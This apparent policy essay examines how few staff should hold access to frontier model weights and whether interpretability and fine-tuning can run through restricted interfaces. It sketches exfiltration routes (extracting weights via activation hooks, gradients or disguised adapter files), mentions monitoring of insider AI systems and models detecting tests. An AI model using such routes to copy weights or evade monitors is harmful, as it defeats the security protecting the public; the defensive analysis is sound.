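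Thiergart and colleagues would keep protected models in "Weight Enclaves", isolated parts of a network that has no outside connection. Training, fine-tuning and interpretability research on those models would happen inside an enclave, using only code that has passed testing and carries a valid signature. They would prohibit interactive coding there, so nobody could type a command, look at the result and try another.

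The newer standard is stricter than RAND's approach. RAND's output-limited server is meant to let people run arbitrary code, and even at SL5, RAND expected some interpretability researchers to work directly with the weights on an isolated network. The newer standard would move quick experiments to the wider network outside the enclaves, where people and AI systems could run unreviewed code but would not have direct access to the protected weights.

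The standard keeps RAND's idea of a physical limit on output and includes ways to work within it, such as summarising results before they leave the enclave. It does not set the limit, and Thiergart and colleagues list the thresholds as an open question. Like RAND, they assume that models are much larger than the outputs people need from them.

The standard also does not cap the number of people with access. It sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, with stricter vetting and monitoring at each higher level, and reserves the highest for custodians of the weights. Only custodians may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two authorised people must always be present. Every access point to the network must be inside one of these areas, so a researcher who is not a custodian would need a custodian as an escort whenever she worked there. A developer with hundreds of researchers on the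 network would have to clear many of them as custodians or employ many escorts. The rules could therefore increase the number of people with the highest clearance while reducing what each person can do with the weights.

Thiergart's team is now building mock data centres to the SL5 standard in coordination with frontier developers, according to her profile at MATS, an AI safety research programme. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, RAND's lead author, calls for a national effort to reach the same level. NIST, the US government's standards agency, is preparing security controls for AI systems that will cover model weights among other components.

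## The case for leaving access broad

Some of RAND's experts opposed deep cuts, saying they would not be necessary, feasible or justified. RAND did not record their reasons, and a person can hold any one of these views without the others. One security chief may think that research could continue with only 20 people able to read the weights, but consider the cut unnecessary because her monitoring would catch a thief anyway. Another may expect the cut to prevent thefts but consider it unjustified because a rival would pull ahead.

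### The cost to daily research

The argument that deep cuts to access are infeasible starts from how AI researchers work. They change something, run the model, look at the result and decide what to try next, often several times a day. A fixed set of approved functions covers only the methods its designers knew about, so a researcher with a new method often has to ask for another function and wait.

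How much approvals slow a researcher down depends on how often she needs them and how long each one takes. Suppose a project consists of 20 two-hour experiments, each depending on the result of the one before. Without approvals, it takes 40 hours, or one working week. If every experiment needs an approval that takes a working day, the project takes five weeks. If only two experiments need one, it takes seven working days. But if those two approvals take a week each, the project takes three weeks.

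Besides requiring approvals, strict access controls can interrupt research in other ways. Security software sometimes locks an account by mistake, and the researcher has to wait until someone unlocks it. She may also be unable to export a large set of results because they might reveal too much about the weights. Strict rules could also make hiring harder. According to the Reuters report that NDTV carried, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, partly to attract staff and partly because they think it leads to breakthroughs.

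A restricted interface may also have security flaws of its own. Only the developer's staff would use an in-house tool, so fewer people would have the chance to find its bugs than with popular public software, which has thousands of outside users. Each engineer who helps build it could also plant a flaw on purpose. RAND recommends keeping any code that touches the weights small and simple, so that people can check it thoroughly. That is sensible, but such code also does less, and limited functionality was the researchers' original complaint.

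RAND accepts that SL4, the security level meant to stop most state-sponsored hackers, requires "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency than previous levels". These compromises come from leaving attackers fewer ways in, not from shortening the list of people with access, which RAND already does at SL3. This is a bigger problem for RAND's own proposal than for the experts who wanted a few tens of people to have access, because RAND offered restricted interfaces as a way to preserve productivity, and at SL4 much of the lost productivity would come from those interfaces.

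### A cost that nobody has measured

No frontier developer appears to have published a measurement of how much restricting access to weights slowed its research. The closest evidence is remarks about OpenAI, which by mid-2025 was limiting sensitive projects to staff formally admitted to them. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*, which draws on the same reporting, says the system frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

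These are anecdotes about who could know of a project, and neither outlet quantifies the delay. The person quoted in SiliconANGLE also said things had improved, with more people getting access to what they needed but not to everything else. If so, much of the early friction came from crude rules, and OpenAI reduced it by making them more precise.

Only one figure indicates how much effort security can take. In August 2026, a senior OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, according to one of the people who spoke to Reuters for the report in NDTV. Those engineers were improving security in general, so the figure is little help in estimating how much effort it would take to let fewer people read the weights.

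Estimates of how much restricting access would slow research are therefore opinions, including those of the experts who thought researchers could easily work under the limits. A developer could measure the effect by moving half of a group of similar teams to a restricted interface for three months and comparing how much work each half finished. Until somebody does this, "infeasible" is too strong a word for deep cuts in access. The arguments show that such cuts could slow research substantially, and that the slowdown depends mostly on how many researchers regularly need something the interface does not offer.

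### Other ways to protect the file

A developer that can stop people from removing the weights may not need to cut access, even if it could. The better its other defences are, the less it gains from cutting access. In the earlier illustration, where each person has a 0.1% chance of being compromised each year, cutting the group from 1,000 people to 100 lowers the yearly risk of losing the weights by more than 50 percentage points. If other defences already stop nine in ten attempts to remove the weights, the same cut lowers the risk by only about 8.5 points, from 9.5% to 1%.

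People who want to keep access broad find monitoring appealing because it leaves researchers free to work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a plan for an "eyes on everything" state. Anthropic would keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems.

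Logging does not stop a theft, however. An engineer with direct access might copy the weights in a few hours, so a monitoring system would have to detect and block the copying before it finished. It would also have to distinguish theft from the legitimate use of the same file by many colleagues, which gets harder as the group grows. Limiting access to fewer people makes monitoring easier, and RAND treats the two as complementary, describing both reducing the number of authorised people and securing the interfaces as critical parts of stopping insiders.

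In its policy, Anthropic recommends that developers throughout the industry make sure even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not use models capable of automating AI research to cause a catastrophe. The recommendation covers misuse of a model inside the company as well as changes to the model itself. Anthropic expects this to take "strong internal compartmentalization, controls and/or monitoring". This wording leaves room for broad access if controls and monitoring are strong enough, but it can also be read as calling for compartmentalization as well, which would favor a short access list.

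Two extreme opinions that RAND recorded give little support to broad access. Some experts thought that RAND's SL3 benchmark was enough to stop every kind of attacker, but that benchmark already includes RAND's caps of 20 to 100 people. Others thought that no system could ever be a significant obstacle to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Even if they are right, a short access list could still stop a criminal gang or a disgruntled employee, and it matters how many different groups obtain a dangerous model.

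### Knowledge that many people must share

Another argument for leaving access broad is that the weights are only part of what a developer has to lose. RAND's second study, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, is about "algorithmic insights", the new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. They cite an estimate that such advances halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer with the latest methods needs about a third as much computing as one whose methods are a year old.

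A stolen model is useful immediately but soon falls behind newer ones, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the technique before it was published would have had no model to use, but could have made every language model they trained later much more useful.

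Many employees need this knowledge to do their jobs, because engineers cannot apply a technique they don't know. It can also leak easily. Experts at the study's workshop said that an overheard phone call could reveal even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which is central to today's language models.

In 2023, an outsider broke into OpenAI's systems and took details about GPT-4, according to a Reuters report published by NDTV. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. If that is right, reducing the number of people who could read GPT-4's weights would not have prevented the theft.

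Researchers already know how the model was trained, so a developer might see little sense in locking them out of the weights. The strength of this argument depends on whom the developer is worried about. A thief who steals the training methods still needs the computing power, data and engineers to train a frontier model, while one who steals the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model. The methods may matter more if the worry is that a rival company or state will catch up. But the weights matter far more for keeping a dangerous model from a terrorist group, which could not train one itself.

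Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not suggest protecting weights less. They say that protecting insights requires suitable security for the weights first and then further measures, and note that weights can themselves reveal some of the methods behind them. They also want developers to limit who learns about sensitive research. At their second security level, teams would share it informally with those who need it. At the fifth, nobody could have access to more than one of the most sensitive areas of knowledge, even though AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several.

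Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict more with productivity when a developer is protecting insights rather than weights. Weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, while protecting insights means restricting what people say, write and carry around. On this view, limits on weights are among the less disruptive protections a developer could adopt. They describe a developer that might reasonably protect its weights against state hackers while giving its insights only basic protection. But their evidence comes mainly from security specialists, and only one of the study's 20 participants had expertise in AI research, so it is a better guide to how secrets escape than to how much secrecy researchers can work with.

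### Competition

In the second RAND study, the experts mostly accepted both that strong security was needed and that it would be expensive, whichever they stressed. They disagreed about whether the benefits were worth the cost for a particular organisation. The claim that deep cuts to access are unjustified is a judgement about this trade-off, usually based on competition.

Anthropic makes a version of the argument. It says in its policy that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and more careful ones could no longer do their safety research. Anthropic now recommends security at roughly RAND's SL4 for the whole industry but does not promise to follow that recommendation alone. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that the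 company was not lowering any of its existing protections, though GovAI's first reaction to the new policy was "rather negative".

This reasoning was about pausing development, and it applies less well to restricting access. A developer that lets fewer people read its weights still trains models, perhaps a little more slowly, so the strength of the argument depends on the size of the slowdown.

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, thinks AI companies won't accept even a small delay. He wrote on X that competition is so intense that their leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even when the threat comes from America's greatest adversaries. This is one former employee's opinion about leaders' priorities, and it doesn't show that those priorities are right. Some OpenAI staff who had raised security concerns reached a similar view of their management, according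 to the Reuters report in NDTV. OpenAI responded by pointing to its heavy spending on security.

A developer that cares only about its competitive position still has to weigh research speed against the risk of theft, because a theft can also erase its lead. Suppose that restricting access slows research by 10%, which puts the developer about five weeks behind where it would have been after a year. Suppose also that it is six months ahead of its rivals and that a theft would erase the whole lead. Restricting access is then worth the delay if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by at least 20 percentage points. Cutting access from 1,000 people to 100 lowers that chance by well over 20 points if the developer has no other defences, but by less than 20 if those defences already stop nine in ten attempts to remove the weights.

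These invented numbers leave out the harm that a stolen model could do to everyone else, which a developer thinking only about its lead would ignore. If that harm could be catastrophic, preventing even a small chance of theft may be worth five weeks. The answer therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the model is, and Anthropic's recommendations reflect this. For a model that could help people with basic scientific training produce known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. It recommends something like SL4 only when a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, or could automate AI research.

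A developer whose models are well short of those thresholds has a reasonable case for leaving access broad. But it should start preparing to restrict access before its models cross one, because secure facilities and staff screening take a long time to set up.

### Losing safety research first

Some people who worry about dangerous AI also have a reason to oppose tight limits, which could hinder safety research. If a developer could give only 100 people flexible access to its newest model, it might choose mostly people from the teams that build and sell its products. Much safety research consists of testing the most capable model available, for example by training it in different ways or checking whether a monitoring system notices when it misbehaves. Researchers who could study only older models might miss problems that appear only in the newest one.

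If companies limited access to weights, they might not give safety staff priority, but a developer could avoid this problem by reserving places for them. Many safety experiments require only sending prompts to a model or training it through approved functions, neither of which reveals the weights. Interpretability researchers are harder to accommodate because they study what happens inside the model and cannot work from its answers alone.

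## Whether interpretability research needs the raw weights

Interpretability researchers might look for where a model stores a fact, or check whether it has detected a test. Popular software for this work gives users the full weights, so, as RAND conceded, it fits none of RAND's three protected designs. A developer has to trust its whole interpretability team with direct access if the research itself requires the full weights. If it doesn't, somebody could write software that doesn't expose them.

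### Why the usual software exposes the weights

Researchers usually study small models by loading the weights into their own program, often a notebook, and adding code that runs between the model's steps. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes several libraries for this, including TransformerLens, pyvene and baukit, all meant for experiments on computers that the researcher controls. The researcher could save the weights to disk with one more line of code, which is harmless if anyone can already download the model.

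TransformerLens reads the weight values and converts them to a standard format, which is probably why it took about three times as long as the other libraries to load a model. A server could do this conversion without showing anyone the converted weights.

### What each method reads

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through dozens of layers, each of which adjusts it. These numbers are the activations, and the length of the list is the model's width. Unlike the weights, the activations change from prompt to prompt. Some interpretability methods also use gradients.

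| Method | What the researcher does | What the code has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Trains a small classifier to detect something, such as a lie, from inside the model | Activations |
| Steering | Adds a chosen pattern to the activations and sees how the answer changes | Activations |
| Activation patching | Copies activations from one prompt into the processing of another | Activations |
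| Attribution | Estimates which parts of the model influenced an answer most | Activations and gradients |
| Sparse dictionaries | Learns a large set of patterns, a few of which add up to any given activation | Activations for a great many tokens |
| Direct circuit analysis | Works out from the weights how one part of the model affects another | Weights |
| Weight decomposition | Splits tables of weights into simpler pieces | Weights |
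| Comparing two models | Subtracts one model's weights from another's to see what training changed | Both sets of weights |

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues demonstrate activation patching on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. They gave the model two unfinished sentences, one about which city the Colosseum is in and one about the Louvre. At an early layer, they replaced the activations for the last token of "Louvre" with those for the last token of "Colosseum". The model then completed the Louvre sentence with "Rome" instead of "Paris", which suggests that those activations carried the information it used to name the city. The experiment involves running the model and changing its activations, but the researcher has no reason to look at the weights.

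### Why the analysis has to run beside the weights

A developer could keep the weights on a server and send the activations to the researcher's own computer. This works for a few prompts but not for large experiments, because activations take up so much space. Each layer of Llama 3.1 70B outputs 8,192 activations per token, which take up about 16 KB at two bytes each. A researcher who wanted to train a sparse dictionary on a billion tokens would need about 16 TB of activations from just one layer, over 100 times the size of the model.

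With RAND's example quota of 1 GB a month, a researcher could take out the activations for about 61,000 tokens, the length of a short novel. The activations for a billion tokens, about 16 TB, would take over 1,300 years. If she had RAND's 400 KB an hour to herself, she would get 24 tokens an hour. Raising the limit enough to take out a billion tokens' activations in a month would defeat its purpose, since the model's 140 GB of weights could then be taken out in about six hours.

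The analysis therefore has to run on the server that holds the weights, and only summaries should leave it. These can be very small. A simple probe for this layer is a list of 8,192 numbers, which takes 16 KB. For a dictionary of 100,000 patterns, listing the ten places in the text where each pattern was strongest would take about 8 MB. The dictionary itself would take over 3 GB, so it should stay on the server too.

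Moving activations between machines is slow even when theft isn't a concern. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared their system with Petals, which sends activations to the researcher's machine for editing and then takes them back. The two systems ran models at about the same speed, but their system was significantly faster at activation patching because it edited the activations on the server and returned only the result.

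### Anthropic's Garcon

Anthropic was already working this way in 2021. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes an internal tool that the company built because its models had become too large to study in a notebook. A researcher starts a server that loads the model, then connects to it from her notebook. She can attach Python code to named points inside the model, and when the model reaches one of them, the code can record the activations, change them or calculate a summary.

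One of their uses was finding the text that most strongly activates each neuron, a single unit within a layer. Code on the server kept a running list of the top ten examples for each neuron as the model processed potentially millions of examples. Elhage and colleagues estimated that returning all the activations to the user would have made this orders of magnitude slower.

The team came to use Garcon for "essentially all" of its interpretability work, even on models small enough to run in a notebook. Servers kept commonly used models loaded, so researchers could start experiments without waiting. This is good evidence that a remote interface can suit interpretability researchers, because they chose it for convenience and were not made to use it for security.

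Garcon did not prevent staff from copying the weights, however. It had a function that returned any table of weights by name, and staff could also download the weights directly from storage. Deleting that function would not have been enough, since researchers could send the server their own code to do the same thing. Anthropic would also have had to limit the server's output to protect the weights.

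Such a limit might have disrupted some of the team's work. Elhage and colleagues said it was not uncommon to manipulate tens of gigabytes of data in an experiment. Much of that data may never have left the server, but an experiment that sent 10 GB to a researcher's notebook would use up ten months of a 1 GB monthly quota. The researcher would have to rewrite the experiment to do more of the analysis on the server.

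### NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an American research service developed at Northeastern University, lets many researchers share large models. They use it through a free library called NNsight, which lets them run experiments on a model without having its weights themselves.

1. NNsight gives the researcher's computer an outline of the model, with the size of every table of weights but none of the values.
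2. She writes code that says which activations to read or change. NNsight records these instructions rather than carrying them out.
3. NNsight sends the recorded instructions to NDIF.
4. NDIF's server runs the model and carries out each instruction at the right point.
5. The server returns only the values that she marked for saving.

The service supports every activation method in the table above, as well as gradients. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues include sample code for training a probe on Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists that model as available and says users can also deploy checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in a model's training.

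NDIF users cannot permanently alter a shared model or open one whose provider has not authorised them. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, they also cannot access the model's weights directly and work with a copy instead. This rule protects other users' experiments from interference. It has little to do with secrecy, since the weights of the models NDIF hosts are public. The system has therefore not had to resist attempts to steal them.

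Installing NNsight would not by itself keep a developer's weights secret. Its page on PyPI, the public catalogue of Python software, shows how to pass activations from a middle layer straight to the model's output layer. In most language models, the output layer multiplies its input by a table of weights. If NNsight accepts any input at that point, a user could read out the table one column at a time, as with a single-layer model.

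NNsight has an advantage over Garcon because its recorded instructions form a list that security software could inspect before running anything, whereas arbitrary Python code is much harder to check. By January 2026, NDIF also had a list of approved Python modules for remote code. Inspection will not catch every harmful combination of harmless-looking steps, so the developer would still need an output limit. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think companies could offer such a service while keeping their weights secret, and encourage them to do so.

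### How much slower remote work is

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a batch of 32 examples. With Llama 3.1 70B, it took 2.0 seconds on a local machine and 2.4 seconds remotely through NDIF. With the 8B model, it took 0.3 seconds locally and 1.0 second remotely. The extra time remotely comes mostly from communication, so it matters less as models grow. Loading the 70B model locally took another 44 seconds, while NDIF had it ready in under one second, so a researcher's first experiment of the day would be much faster remotely.

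Sharing a server can add a longer wait. When the team simulated 1 to 100 people using NDIF at once, the typical response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users, because the server handled requests one after another. A developer could run more servers, but each would need its own protected copy of the weights. The tests also left out the security checks a developer would add.

*vLLM-Lens*, a newer tool whose code is in the UK AI Security Institute's public repository, is designed for models with up to a trillion weights. Its developers ran three lie-detection probes on 371 samples with Kimi K2.5, a model of that size, in under four and a half minutes on four machines. In a test on a smaller model, extracting activations was about 20% slower than running the model alone. vLLM-Lens was also 8 to 45 times faster than the alternatives its developers tried, but they had tuned it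 on the cluster used for the comparison and expected a new version of NNsight to close most of the gap.

*vLLM-Lens* can do much less than NNsight. It only reads and changes the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer updates. This limits researchers but helps security, because a team could vet a few fixed operations much more easily than a general programming tool. The tool returns activations to the user, so a developer would still have to control how much data came out.

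### A study of Claude, step by step

The tests above used models that anyone can download. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's own models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. To find out which concepts a model is working with but has not put into words, they built a "Jacobian lens", which translates the activations at a given layer into words the model is inclined to say next or later.

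The lens for layer ℓ is a table of numbers, *J*<sub>ℓ</sub>. It records how much each number in the final layer would change, on average, if each number in layer ℓ changed slightly:

*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ</sub>

Here *h* is the list of activations at a layer, and the average covers every position in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a layer's activations by *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> gives an estimate of their effect on the final layer. The model's output weights then turn that estimate into a ranking of words.

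In one experiment, researchers told Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "Soccer" ranked highly in the lens. When they replaced the "Soccer" pattern with the "Rugby" pattern, Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. Such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

| Step in the study | What the code had to read | What the researchers needed to see |
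|---|---|---|
| Building the lens | Activations and gradients | Nothing, since the lens could stay on the server |
| Reading words through it | Activations, the lens and the output weights | Short lists of words |
| Swapping one concept for another | Activations and the lens patterns for both words | The model's new answer |
| Comparing Claude before and after its training as an assistant | Activations from both versions | Short lists of words |
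| Testing how broadly the lens patterns interact with the weights | Weights | Summary statistics |
| Training the model to reflect on ethical principles | Gradients for the weights, which the training changes | The model's behaviour afterwards |

The last column is a judgement about what the methods require, not a record of what Anthropic's staff could open. By that judgement, most of the study needed only activations and gradients, with the output weights used as usual to produce words. One comparison required code to read weights throughout the model, and the training step required code to change them, but no step required a person to have the weights file.

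The study shows that a restricted interface has to offer more than the training functions RAND gives as examples, because building the lens requires gradients for the model's middle layers. A security team would have to vet additional functions or let the researchers run their own code under an output limit.

The lens itself should stay on the server. At a model width of 8,192, its table for one layer takes 134 MB, and the tables for the 25 layers on which Gurnee and colleagues report results would take over 3 GB. The tables also contain information about the weights. If a model's layers only multiplied their inputs by tables of weights, each lens table would be exactly the product of the later layers' weights. Real models are more complicated, but a security team would be wise to treat the lens as sensitive. The words it produces reveal far less, and the top ten at each of 25 layers for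 every token in a 100-token prompt fit in about 100 KB.

### The methods that do read the weights

In direct circuit analysis, researchers try to work out what a model will do from its weights alone. For example, parts of a model called attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and two tables of weights determine which tokens a head draws information from. A researcher can multiply those tables together to learn something about the head without running a prompt. Anthropic's interpretability team published a framework for this kind of analysis on its Transformer Circuits Thread in 2021 and demonstrated it on toy models.

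Even when researchers study the weights directly, a computer does nearly all the reading. A single table of 8,192 by 8,192 weights has 67 million values. At RAND's estimate of 100 bits a second, a person would need 31 days without sleep to read it, even with each weight rounded to 4 bits. Researchers instead look at charts, rankings and perhaps a few hundred selected values, including when they split a table into simpler pieces or subtract one model's weights from another's to see which tables changed most.

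Researchers who use these methods to analyse weights may need to see some of the values, while those who use probes, steering, patching or sparse dictionaries need not see any. None of the methods requires a person to be able to copy the whole file. Weight analysis is harder to fit into a set of vetted functions, because a researcher may want to look up any weight, and RAND warned that a function allowing this could leak the whole model. A server that runs any code but limits the output, or a sealed room, would suit this work better. A monthly quota of 1 GB would cover thousands of charts but only seven complete tables of that size.

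Researchers can do less work on the protected model by developing a method on a public model first and then running the finished code on the protected one. Many already work on small models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that about 61% of those published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gets 25%. But some findings appear only in large models. *vLLM-Lens* cites research that found Kimi K2.5 could tell when it was being tested, while smaller models showed no sign of this. A researcher studying such a finding has to explore the large model itself, and slow approvals would seriously hinder that work even if the interface supported every method.

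Engineers also have to build and repair the interface. Garcon took only about 1,000 lines of code, but it relied heavily on software Anthropic already had, and the points where researchers could attach code varied between models. Engineers can do much of this work with public models or random weights. When a fault appears only with the real weights, a few engineers may temporarily need closer access to them, but far fewer than the number of people who use the interface.

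## Whether training and fine-tuning experiments need the raw weights

Training changes a model's weights thousands of times, whereas most interpretability research leaves them unchanged. The training code has to read and overwrite the weights at every step, but the person running the experiment rarely looks at them. Some companies already let customers train large models without handing over the weights.

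### One training step

*Custom Loss Functions*, part of Thinking Machines' documentation for its training service, Tinker, includes an example in which a researcher trains a model on a multiple-choice question about the capital of France. The right answer is B, Paris. Suppose the model initially gives A a probability of 20%, B 50%, C 10% and D 20%.

1. The researcher sends the question and the four possible answers to the server. The server runs the model (the forward pass) and returns the logarithm of each answer's probability.
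2. On her own machine, she calculates the loss, which here is minus the logarithm of B's probability. It comes to 0.69 and would fall to zero if the model were certain of B.
3. She works out how the loss would change if each of the four logarithms rose slightly. The results are 0.2 for A, −0.5 for B, 0.1 for C and 0.2 for D. She sends these four numbers to the server.
4. The server works backwards through the layers (the backward pass) to find how each weight affects the four logarithms. It combines this with her numbers to get a gradient for every weight.
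5. The server changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

The calculation splits neatly between two machines because of the chain rule from calculus. If *L* is the loss, *w* is a weight and *ℓ*<sub>i</sub> is the logarithm for answer *i*, then

∂*L*/∂*w* = Σ<sub>i</sub> (∂*L*/∂*ℓ*<sub>i</sub>) × (∂*ℓ*<sub>i</sub>/∂*w*)

The researcher calculates the first factor, which doesn't involve the weights, and the server calculates the second. In the simplest version of step 5, the new weight is *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *η* is the learning rate, a small number that the researcher chooses. So she needs to supply only the examples, the loss and a few settings, and the server can do everything else without her seeing it.

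RAND's forward and backward functions divide the work in a similar way. They would return all the numbers from the model's last layer, which allows a wider range of losses than the few log probabilities that Tinker returns but also gives a thief more information. Even log probabilities can be risky to share, and RAND cites *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, a 2024 paper by Carlini and colleagues.

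The update in step 5 has to happen on the server too. To do it herself, the researcher would need the current weights and a gradient for each one. The gradients alone could reveal the weights. For example, in a model with two layers that only multiply, so that *h* = *W*<sub>2</sub>*W*<sub>1</sub>*x*, the gradient for *W*<sub>1</sub> depends on *W*<sub>2</sub>. By choosing suitable inputs and losses, she could read out *W*<sub>2</sub> one row at a time.

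### Tinker

The AI company Thinking Machines made its training service, Tinker, generally available in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Customers write a short program on an ordinary computer, and Tinker runs the training on the company's AI chips. The main functions in *Tinker* calculate gradients (`forward_backward`), update the weights (`optim_step`), get answers from the partly trained model (`sample`) and save progress (`save_state`). They work on models with between one billion and more than a trillion weights.

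Customers can write any loss that depends on the model's log-probabilities, the logarithms in the example above. Their code stays on their own computers, so nobody can upload a loss function that reads out the weights, which RAND feared someone might do. Custom losses require an extra forward pass. Thinking Machines says they take 1.5 times as much computing as built-in ones and up to three times as long.

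Tinker leaves out some things that a developer's own researchers might want. A custom loss cannot use activations from the middle of the model, so researchers could not use one to train away an activation pattern that seems to accompany lying. The only optimiser (the rule for updating weights) in Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* is Adam, a popular one. Customers also cannot train all of a model's weights, which is called full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *Tinker Documentation* from 2025 listed full fine-tuning and image input as planned features, but a later version describes image input and still not full fine-tuning.

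Tinker's customers can download the weights they have trained. This doesn't expose a secret base model, because the weights of Tinker's base models are public. Thinking Machines also published the full weights of Inkling, its own model, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Tinker is good evidence that researchers can conveniently train a model remotely, but it has not had to keep a base model secret.

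### What a researcher could take away

Tinker trains models with a method called LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small set of new ones, called an adapter. If *W* is a table of *n* by *n* weights, LoRA replaces it with

*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

Here *B* has *n* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *n* columns, and *α* is a fixed scaling number. The rank *r* is usually much smaller than *n*, so *A* and *B* together have far fewer values than *W*.

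Suppose a model has 80 layers, and a researcher trains rank-16 adapters for four tables of 8,192 by 8,192 weights in each layer. Each adapter has 2 × 16 × 8,192 = 262,144 values. The adapters for all 320 tables have about 84 million values and take up 168 MB at two bytes per value. The tables have 256 times as many values and take up 43 GB.

The researcher could export the adapters without exporting the base model, since *A* and *B* record only the change to *W*. RAND's example quota of 1 GB a month would allow five such exports. If she can run her own code on the server, however, somebody has to check that the file contains adapters, because she could instead fill a file of the same size with 336 million of the base model's weights, rounded to 4 bits each. About 1,500 such files would hold a model of 500 billion weights. A service with fixed functions avoids this problem by writing the file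 itself.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models, using ranks from 1 to 512 and trying many learning rates for each. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets. In reinforcement learning, where the model is rewarded for succeeding at a task, LoRA matched it even at rank 1.

They attribute this to how little a model learns from each attempt in reinforcement learning. In one experiment, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems. If each attempt provides one bit of information (right or wrong), the model had only about 320,000 bits to learn, and even the smallest adapter had about three million values to store them in.

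LoRA did worse when there was too much training data for the adapter to absorb, and sometimes when each step used a large batch of examples. Thinking Machines sells LoRA training, so it has an interest in the favourable results, but it reports these limits too. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods leave the weight tables with very different structures. A researcher studying how full training changes a model therefore can't assume that an adapter will show the same changes. If she trains all the weights instead, the result is as large as the base model and just as dangerous if it leaks, so it has to stay on the server.

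### Services that keep the base model secret

Amazon provides better evidence about secret models because its cloud division, AWS, lets customers train Nova, Amazon's own family of models, without releasing the weights. With AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025), customers can start from checkpoints saved during early or later stages of training and mix their own data with Amazon's. They can also run the function that calculates rewards on their own systems. AWS offers full fine-tuning, LoRA, and continued pretraining, which extends the initial general training on large amounts of text. When a job finishes, the customer receives a small file that gives the location of the new model, while AWS keeps the model in escrow storage because the Nova weights are proprietary.

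| Service | Is the base model secret? | What customers can train | What happens to the trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinker | No | Adapters | Customers can download them |
| Amazon Nova | Yes | Adapters or all the weights, including continued pretraining | They stay in Amazon's escrow storage |
| OpenAI's fine-tuning platform | Yes | A few older models | They stay with OpenAI, and customers use the model through its API |

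OpenAI's *Deprecations* says that even active customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. The company had already turned away organisations new to fine-tuning in May 2026. A customer complained in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that the choice of models was already narrow, with supervised fine-tuning only on versions of GPT-4.1 and reinforcement learning only on o4-mini. Companies close services for many reasons, so the closure is poor evidence that remote training was insecure or impractical.

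Training services for outside customers show that common experiments can be done without the raw weights, but not that a developer could run its whole research programme this way. These services offer the kinds of training that many customers want. A customer who wants to try something else can use a public model, but a developer's own researchers may need to try it on the secret model. They also have to build the base model.

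However, more kinds of training are becoming possible remotely. Fireworks AI, another company that sells AI training, supports full fine-tuning through a system that works with Tinker-style code. The customer controls the data, losses and rewards, while the company's machines run the model and the optimiser.

### Work that needs new code

The harder cases mostly involve people who have to write code that reads the weights but don't need to see the values themselves. A fixed set of functions isn't flexible enough for their work, so they need either a server that limits output or colleagues who review the code before it runs.

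A researcher designing a new architecture does not need the weights file. She writes the code that determines what each weight does, then measures how quickly the loss falls and how fast the model runs. She may also want charts of the weights. RAND observed that many more people need to know the architecture than the weights. The weights start out random, so they are not worth stealing at first. But she could add a layer that copies other layers' weights into the model's output, which would leak them later in training, once they are valuable.

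Someone inventing an optimiser writes a new rule for step 5. Her code has to read every gradient and often every weight, for instance to shrink large weights slightly at each step, but she mainly needs to see whether the loss falls faster, along with summaries such as the average size of the changes. She could do this on a server that accepts her code, but not on Tinker.

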